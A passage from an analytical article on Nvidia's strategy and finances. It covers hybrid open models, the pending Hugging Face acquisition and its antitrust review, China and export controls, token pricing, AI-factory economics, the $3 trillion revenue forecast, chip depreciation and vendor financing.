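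He did this partly to learn what future hardware will have to run. Nemotron 3 combines the attention step used in most language models with a *state space model* (SSM). With attention, a prompt ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens, and the KV cache keeps growing. An SSM layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it as each token arrives.

The 60-layer model in the earlier example needed 12 gigabytes of cache for 100,000 tokens. If only eight of its layers used attention and the rest used SSMs, the cache would take 1.6 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the summaries. A summary can lose an exact name or number from much earlier in the text, so designers keep some attention layers.

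If hybrids like Nemotron became standard, customers would need less memory for each user and perhaps fewer of Nvidia's storage racks for KV caches. Nvidia sells memory-heavy racks, so it needs to know about such a shift early. Huang told Stratechery that making open models teaches Nvidia "a lot about the computation". He was less accurate when he told Fridman that Nvidia's early work on GANs, an older kind of image generator, had led step by step to diffusion models. Diffusion models also produce images, but they came mostly from a separate line of research.

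Huang also wants AI to spread to every industry, country and researcher. He thinks that companies should be able to sell their best models as private products, but that researchers can't easily build on AI if everything is private. A hospital, for example, can download an open model, train it further on confidential records and run it on its own computers.

Finally, Huang wants good models for fields where the data isn't mainly language, such as biology, chemistry, weather and robotics. These models often need different designs. For example, a model's prediction of a molecule's energy shouldn't change when the molecule is rotated, so Nvidia makes software for building that symmetry into the model. Huang said Nvidia doesn't discover drugs, but he wants Eli Lilly to have the best biology models for doing so.

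All three reasons also help Nvidia sell chips. A free model lowers the cost of starting an AI project, and every project needs computers. Open models also help customers who would otherwise depend on Google or Anthropic, which both use other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. In a Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson suggested that Nvidia supplies the leaders in a field and then helps everyone else catch up, so that it never depends on a few customers. Huang replied, "No, nothing like that." He said Nvidia has to work at the frontier to build a good platform, and that winning the contest for the best open model isn't important to it.

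Thompson's description fits the effect of the policy even if Huang is right about the motive. But free models tie customers to Nvidia only loosely, because other companies' chips can run them. Nvidia's advantage is that its own GPUs usually run them well from the day they are released. For instance, it trained Nemotron 3 Super in its NVFP4 number format, which Blackwell and Rubin GPUs support directly and many other chips don't.

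### The agreement to buy Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website where developers share open models. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced on 3 September that Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $12,930,300,000. The figure looks like a joke, since 129303 is the number that computers use for the hugging-face emoji.

According to Huang, more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data. He promised that the site would stay open to every model developer and continue to support other companies' chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it.

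Nvidia doesn't own Hugging Face yet. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the deal still needed regulators' approval. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that Nvidia's recent leadership changes had not derailed it. Shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion would go toward retaining employees.

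Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the U.S. Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control an essential way of distributing AI and use it to harm rivals. The department has also investigated for years how Nvidia sells its chips, including whether it pressured buyers, and has reportedly examined whether the company structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. If investigators found such pressure, it would mean that Nvidia's hold on the market comes partly from its contracts as well as from CUDA.

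Nvidia could keep Huang's promises and still gain an advantage. Hugging Face's engineers could optimize popular models for Nvidia's GPUs first and for AMD's a few weeks later. The site could make an Nvidia-based service the default for running models. Nvidia might also learn early which models are becoming popular, and on which chips. EconoTimes reports that the site would not favor Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. That is a stronger commitment than supporting those chips, but outsiders would find it hard to check.

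Users have some protection, because anyone can copy an open model to another site. Moving Hugging Face's 18 million users would be much harder, because they go there for the models and developers put their models there to reach them. Huang's own argument about installed bases is a good reason for regulators to look closely at the deal.

### Chinese engineers and open source

Huang told Fridman that China was "the fastest innovating country in the world today". He said about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese and most of them are still in China. He also credited strong schools, leaders with engineering backgrounds, and fierce competition among provinces and cities. He thinks this competition is why China has so many electric-car and AI companies.

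Huang attributed China's open-source work to the loyalties of its engineers, who he said put family first, friends second and the company third. Engineers talk to brothers and old schoolmates at competing firms, so he argued that a company gains little by keeping its technology secret. It might as well publish the technology and let outsiders help improve it.

The figure of one half has some support. The research group MacroPolo found that 47% of leading authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 28% of leading authors worked there. If nearly all of that 28% were Chinese, about 60% of the Chinese researchers would have stayed, making "mostly" true by a modest margin.

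His cultural explanation is harder to test, and there are simpler commercial ones. A company that is behind the leaders can attract users by giving its model away. Foreign customers who wouldn't send their data to a Chinese service may be willing to download a Chinese model and run it themselves. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the most capable ones private, so Chinese companies evidently protect technology when they can make money from it.

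Open models also explain why Huang wants to sell chips in China. He told Stratechery that Chinese models will spread to the rest of the world because they are open. If Chinese developers build them on American technology, other countries can easily run them on American chips. If they build them on Huawei's chips, Huawei gains that advantage, along with developers who know how to program its chips. The danger is real, since DeepSeek released a model in September 2025 with software for Huawei's chips ready on the first day.

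Nvidia currently expects almost no revenue from data center computing in China. Its August outlook assumed none, and *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the company's $130 billion forecast for the quarter to January also excludes China. American export controls are only part of the reason. Huang told Stratechery he wasn't surprised that China's government had also obstructed Nvidia's sales, because it wants its own chip industry to develop. He said Huawei had just had a record year and that five or six Chinese AI chip companies had gone public.

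Supporters of the controls accept that China may develop its own chips sooner, but they think that denying it the best ones slows its military and its AI companies in the meantime. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, said in December that Huang sees China mainly as a big customer and gives too little weight to security, EconoTimes reports. Huang has an obvious financial interest in the question. His argument is also stronger for older GPUs, which might keep Chinese developers on CUDA at little risk, than for the newest racks, which would give Chinese companies far more computing power right away.

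## Token prices and a $3 trillion Nvidia

Nvidia now plans on almost no sales to Chinese data centers, but Huang still expected the company to become several times larger. When Fridman asked whether it could be worth $10 trillion, Huang made four forecasts, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript:

- Sellers will offer tokens in grades, "like iPhones", from free to premium with several in between.
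- Somebody will soon pay $1,000 per million tokens. "It's not if, it's only when," he said.
- The share of world output spent on computation will be 100 times what it was in the past.
- Nvidia could have $3 trillion in yearly revenue "in the near future".

He gave no dates. He was "absolutely certain" about the share of output, but said only that $3 trillion was possible.

### The price of a token

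Huang had shown a possible price list at GTC a week earlier, with a free tier and tiers at $3, $6, $45 and $150 per million tokens, according to NVIDIA's keynote transcript. The higher tiers use larger models, accept longer prompts and respond faster. All three reduce how many tokens a machine can generate per watt, so the seller has to charge more per token.

Huang said a researcher might use 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, and that a research team would hardly notice the cost. That is $7,500 a day for each researcher, or nearly $1.9 million over 250 working days. A drug company might pay that for a few researchers, but most laboratories couldn't.

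At $1,000 per million, an agent generating 100 tokens a second would cost:

- 100 × 3,600 seconds = 360,000 tokens an hour
- 360,000 × $0.001 = $360 an hour

The same hour would cost $1.08 at $3 per million tokens. An agent that spends 60% of its time waiting for tools would cost $144 an hour at the top price, plus any charge for input.

An agent's hourly rate can be misleading because a faster agent costs more per hour but finishes sooner. At $1,000 per million tokens, a programming task that takes 200,000 tokens costs $200 at any speed. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour would need eight hours for the same task, the agent is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than a quarter of the time and checking its work costs little. Some buyers would accept that price for difficult and urgent work.

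OpenAI had come fairly close to $1,000 before Huang spoke, listing o1-pro at $600 per million output tokens in March 2025. Later premium products were cheaper. OpenAI listed GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 in December 2025, and Anthropic charged $150 for a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same price as Huang's top tier. Both companies have released newer models since then, so these prices are a baseline for the forecast and can't be used to determine whether anyone had reached $1,000 by December 2026.

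Counting only the tokens they could see, buyers had already paid more than that, because sellers also charge for the hidden steps of reasoning models. If o1-pro generated two hidden tokens for each visible one, the visible tokens cost $1,800 per million.

If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate of about 13-fold a year, an ability that sold for $1,000 per million tokens would sell for roughly $77 a year later. A seller could keep charging $1,000 only by continually offering something that cheaper models can't do.

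### How an AI factory earns money

A factory's yearly revenue is:

revenue = tokens per second per megawatt × megawatts × seconds in a year × share of capacity sold × price per token

CoreWeave's test of Vera Rubin implies about 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt for DeepSeek-R1 at a fairly fast response speed. A one-gigawatt factory could then generate 800 million tokens a second, or about 25 quadrillion a year. If it sold 60% of them at $1 per million, its annual revenue would be $15.1 billion.

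Huang put the cost of building such a factory at $60 billion in August, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia. Assume that Nvidia's equipment lasts five years, everything else lasts 15, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour:

- Nvidia's equipment: $40 billion ÷ 5 = $8.0 billion a year
- land, buildings and other equipment: $20 billion ÷ 15 = $1.3 billion
- electricity: 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.08 = $0.7 billion

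The total is $10.0 billion a year, so the factory makes $5.1 billion. The result depends heavily on price and use:

| Share of capacity sold | $0.50 per million | $1 per million | $3 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $6.2 billion loss | $2.5 billion loss | $12.7 billion profit |
| 60% | $2.5 billion loss | $5.1 billion profit | $35.4 billion profit |
| 90% | $1.3 billion profit | $12.7 billion profit | $58.1 billion profit |

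At 60% use, the factory breaks even at 66 cents per million tokens. These figures leave out interest, staff, taxes and the cost of developing a model, which is enormous for a leading AI company. A larger model also generates fewer tokens. If it produced a tenth as many, the factory would need to charge $6.60 per million to break even.

Electricity is only 7% of the cost, although the supply of power limits how many tokens the owner can sell.

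Huang told investors he had heard that recovering invested capital now took less than a year. In this example, the owner would have to sell 90% of capacity at about $3 per million tokens to do that. If the owner sold 60% of capacity at $1 per million, recovering the $60 billion would take just over four years.

The example also shows that very few tokens can sell for $1,000 per million. If this factory sold 60% of its capacity at that price, it would earn $15 trillion a year, about an eighth of the world's economic output. Premium tokens take more computing to generate, but even if the factory produced a hundredth as many, it would earn $150 billion. The top tier can be very profitable for a few sellers, but it can't fill hundreds of gigawatt-scale data centers. Huang seems to agree, since he told investors in August that the vast majority of data centers would use only Vera Rubin racks,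 without Groq racks.

In the keynote, Huang divided a factory's power equally among four tiers, one of them free. He calculated that Blackwell would earn five times as much as Hopper, and Vera Rubin five times as much as Blackwell. The free tier attracts customers but earns nothing directly, so paid tokens have to cover its costs. If a quarter of the tokens in the example were free, the break-even price for the rest would rise from 66 to 88 cents.

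His calculation also keeps prices fixed while output rises. That is reasonable for the first company to install a new rack. Once its competitors have the same racks, they can all generate more tokens, and some will cut prices to win customers. Users would then get much of the gain that Huang assigned to the factory's owner.

### Where the $40 billion per gigawatt comes from

The primary source for this figure is NVIDIA's earnings call of 26 August 2026. Kress said the company's "revenue opportunity" had grown from roughly $18 billion per gigawatt with Hopper to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang repeated the numbers and guessed that a gigawatt of ordinary computers had once brought in $3 billion to $5 billion for its suppliers.

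The $40 billion opportunity includes CPUs, several kinds of network and Groq chips, so a customer who buys only some of these will pay Nvidia less.

In the March keynote, Huang also used the $40 billion figure for what a gigawatt site costs over 15 years "even when you put nothing on it". His August figures leave only about $20 billion for everything Nvidia doesn't sell. Interest may explain most of the difference, since repaying a $20 billion loan over 15 years at 8% costs about $35 billion in total.

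An analyst asked in August whether $40 billion per gigawatt might become $60 billion or $80 billion. Huang replied that the perfect answer was "infinity per gigawatt", because owners want as much computing as possible from each site. A higher price is good for customers only if their income per gigawatt rises as fast as the price.

### From $216 billion to $3 trillion

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the last before the interview, Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion, according to NVIDIA (2026). It has grown very quickly since:

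| Period | Revenue | Annual rate | Growth needed to reach $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter to January 2026 | $68.1 billion | $272 billion | 11 times |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $463 billion | 6.5 times |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | $520 billion | 5.8 times |

If Nvidia meets its forecast for the current quarter, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion. Kress expects revenue to grow about 75% the following year, which would bring it to roughly $740 billion. She repeated that outlook on 1 December and said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

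Nvidia would then have about the same revenue as Walmart or Amazon, the largest companies in the world by sales, and would still need to quadruple it to reach $3 trillion. If revenue kept growing by 75% a year, it would pass $3 trillion in fiscal 2031, which ends in January 2031. At 40% a year it would do so in fiscal 2033, and at 20% in fiscal 2036.

Huang's shorter-term forecasts have been too low. In March he said he could see at least $1 trillion of demand for Blackwell and Rubin through 2027, up from $500 billion through 2026 a year earlier. Nvidia's results and forecasts now add up to about $1.4 trillion for the three fiscal years that roughly match 2025 to 2027. This total includes some other products, but most of it is data center sales. Outside forecasters were also too cautious. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they projected roughly $570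 billion for fiscal 2028 before Nvidia gave its own outlook in August.

But that record came from orders and conversations with customers who were already planning data centers, and nobody has placed orders for a $3 trillion year. In August 2025, Converge Digest reports, Nvidia described AI infrastructure as a $3 trillion to $4 trillion opportunity, a figure that covered the whole industry over the rest of the decade. Seven months later, Huang was discussing $3 trillion in a single year for Nvidia alone.

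### What a $3 trillion year would require

Huang said that he saw no physical limit that would prevent this and that "surely we will have the energy". At $40 billion per gigawatt, $3 trillion would mean:

- 75 gigawatts of new equipment a year
- 375 gigawatts running at once, if equipment lasts five years
- about 11% of the world's present electricity use, if it all runs continuously

That is about three quarters of what the United States now uses. It is physically possible, but power companies would have to build on a scale that is hard to imagine within a few years, given the equipment shortages and connection queues of 2026. Nvidia could reach the same revenue with half as much power if it earned $80 billion per gigawatt.

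By the earlier estimate, a gigawatt factory costs $10 billion a year to own and run, so customers would also need about $3.8 trillion a year in revenue just to cover the basic costs of 375 of them. At CoreWeave's rate, the factories could run three billion agents at once, nearly one for every worker in the world, with each agent generating 100 tokens a second.

This would be a huge industry, but not an absurd one. Workers worldwide earn roughly $65 trillion a year, and $3.8 trillion is about 6% of that. Buyers might spend that much if agents could do a tenth of the world's paid work at a lower cost, but not if agents mainly help office workers write emails and programs a little faster. The forecast depends far more on how much work agents can do than on how many chips Nvidia can make.

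### A hundred times what?

World output is about $125 trillion a year, so $3 trillion in Nvidia sales would be 2.4% of it. Output counts only the value each company adds, but comparing Nvidia's sales with it is still reasonable because statisticians count the full price of a finished computer as investment when a data center buys it.

Huang didn't say which past share he was multiplying by 100. The choice makes his claim impossible, astonishing or already true:

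| What counts as "computation" | Past share of world output | 100 times that share |
|---|---|---|
| All spending on information technology in 2023, about $4.7 trillion | 4.4% | 440% |
| Data center equipment in 2023, about $240 billion | 0.23% | 23% |
| Nvidia's data center sales in fiscal 2020, about $3 billion | 0.0034% | 0.34% |

The research firm Gartner estimated the spending totals in the top two rows. The top row is impossible, because a share can't exceed 100%. In the middle row, the world would spend nearly a quarter of its output on data center equipment, about as much as it now spends on investment of every kind. Nvidia has already reached the share in the bottom row, with data center sales at an annual rate of $430 billion in the October quarter.

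The claim also doesn't fit Huang's revenue forecast very well. If computation made up 23% of today's world output, it would be worth about $29 trillion, and $3 trillion in revenue would give Nvidia only a tenth of that. He probably meant that computing would become a far larger part of the economy and chose 100 as a round number, but nobody can test the claim without a baseline.

### How fast chips lose value

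Skeptics argue that companies are building AI factories faster than customers will ever pay for them. Their case depends partly on how long chips last. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry claimed that large technology companies were spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, making their profits look larger. He thought the chips had a useful life of two or three years, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 through 2028.

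If Nvidia's equipment in the gigawatt example lasts three years instead of five, it costs $13.3 billion a year instead of $8 billion. At $1 per million tokens and 60% use, the $5.1 billion profit becomes a loss of about $0.2 billion.

A working chip can become worthless if the power it uses is worth more than the chip. A site with fixed power can generate five to ten times as many tokens by replacing the first Grace Blackwell racks with Vera Rubin. Huang made the same point in March 2025, when he joked that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Amazon had already shortened the life it assumes for some servers from six years to five, partly because AI technology was changing quickly.

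Rents for the even older Ampere chips have risen, which contradicts the joke. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* also reported in May that demand for existing GPUs was pushing up prices. Old chips can do lighter work, and Nvidia's software updates keep improving them.

This is strong evidence that chips can earn money for more than three years during a shortage, but it can't show what they will be worth afterwards. Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until at least January 2028, so old chips may not be priced in a market without a shortage before then. The first Vera Rubin racks will be less than two years old at that point.

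### Suppliers who finance their customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. Suppose it invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on Nvidia's equipment, returning the money to Nvidia as revenue. At a 75% gross margin, the equipment costs $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia has effectively exchanged $2.5 billion of goods for shares in the developer. Those shares are valuable if the developer's customers eventually pay enough for its services. If they don't, Nvidia has reported $10 billion in sales that it funded itself.

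Kress told investors in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. Nvidia had also agreed to support one unnamed developer's credit for almost two gigawatts of computing, in addition to its guarantees for OpenAI's campus in Ohio. It promises some of the newer cloud companies that it will pay for part of a site's capacity, and it takes a share of revenue above a minimum. According to Shilov, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totaled $540 billion by November, including the $390 billion for supplies.

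Kress acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing", but said that the investments were a small part of Nvidia's expected free cash flow, that outside lenders judge each deal for themselves, and that other customers could use the equipment if a developer failed. She expected developers that rely on the company's finances to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business the next year. That would be around $185 billion at the latest forecast.

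The scale of that support makes the concern serious, although most of Nvidia's sales don't depend on it. Her point about reusing equipment is convincing if one developer fails because a competitor takes its customers, but much weaker if demand falls everywhere, because few other customers would want the chips. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent heavily to new telecom companies in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of them went bankrupt around the same time.

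Nvidia has also arranged for six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. This would reduce the developers' reliance on Nvidia's money and move much of the risk to the people whose savings these firms manage.

### Revenue against spending

If the five largest cloud companies put all their expected 2027 capital spending of $1.3 trillion into AI factories at $60 billion per gigawatt, they would build about 22 gigawatts. These factories would need about $220 billion in annual revenue to cover basic costs, on top of what earlier data centers need. Some of the spending is for other purposes, so the real requirement is lower.

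Kress pointed to strong sales by AI companies. Nearly 20 startups now have annual revenue above $1 billion, compared with 13 at the end of 2025, and cloud companies have more than $2 trillion in unfulfilled orders. But those orders depend on customers being able to pay. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, when its annual revenue was around $20 billion. Kress said that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. At $40 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would owe Nvidia $480 billion, which it can't yet pay out of its own earnings.

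Another of Kress's figures inadvertently supports the skeptics. Venture capitalists invested over $400 billion in AI in the first half of 2026, and she said that startups spend roughly 70% of their venture funding on computing. That comes to about $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's total revenue of $178 billion in the six months to July. Startups may spend the money over several years, and much of it goes to cloud companies and other suppliers. Even so, investors rather than users are evidently paying for a large part of the demand.

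### The evidence of demand and Huang's reply

Nvidia's sales are the best evidence against an immediate collapse. Estrada wrote in August that the company had given AI bubble skeptics "their toughest rebuttal yet". Revenue had doubled in a year, and Huang said it would have grown faster with more supply. About half of the data center business came from outside the largest cloud companies.

Skeptics doubt that customers will make money from the chips they buy, and these figures show only that customers want the chips. Chip sales are highest while companies are building, whether or not they have built too much.

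Fortune (2026) reports that Huang has answered talk of a bubble by describing three changes that each justify heavy investment. Ordinary computing is moving from CPUs to GPUs, older machine learning is giving way to generative AI, and generative AI is giving way to agents. He said that lower costs and higher revenue had already fully paid for the first two. This is a good argument for part of the spending, because a company that uses GPUs to choose better advertisements, for example, can measure the extra income within weeks. But Huang described agents as a new layer that needs investment, and they account for much of the growth he expects.

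Huang said investors can easily picture a company taking 10% of a rival's sales, but Nvidia has no larger rival to take sales from, and almost everything he was describing doesn't exist yet. He recalled a chief executive telling him that a company without its own chip factories could never exceed $1 billion in revenue. Somebody else said Nvidia would never pass $25 billion, but it now sells more than that every three weeks.

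Huang is right that today's market is a poor guide to the size of a new one. In 2006, nobody could have worked out the size of the smartphone app market by studying phone sales. But his argument would support a forecast of $30 trillion as well as one of $3 trillion. Other companies have also built for new markets that never appeared. The old predictions about Nvidia failed because customers found profitable uses for far more chips. A forecast of $3 trillion needs similar evidence that customers will find profitable uses for agents.

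### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the AI developers' financial accounts. If customer revenue covers their computing costs, including the full cost of replacing chips, the spending is sound. The skeptics are right if the developers still need new investors every year after their growth slows. Revenue growth alone isn't enough evidence, because a company can grow very quickly by selling tokens for less than they cost.

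Chip rental prices after the shortage ends will show how long the equipment stays economically useful. If four-year-old GPUs still earn well above the cost of their power and space when new ones are readily available, spreading their cost over five or six years is fair. Data on how much capacity owners sell would also help, but few publish it.

For the $3 trillion forecast to hold, people and businesses would have to spend close to $4 trillion a year on AI services, not counting what AI companies pay each other. Nvidia could reach $3 trillion before spending reaches that level if its customers built ahead of demand, but it could stay there for only a year or two.

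The skeptics could be right about the investments even if Huang is right about the technology. Internet traffic kept growing after the crash of 2000, and people eventually used much of the fiber-optic cable that bankrupt companies had laid. Cisco, which sold equipment for that network, was briefly the most valuable company in the world, but its shares didn't return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.
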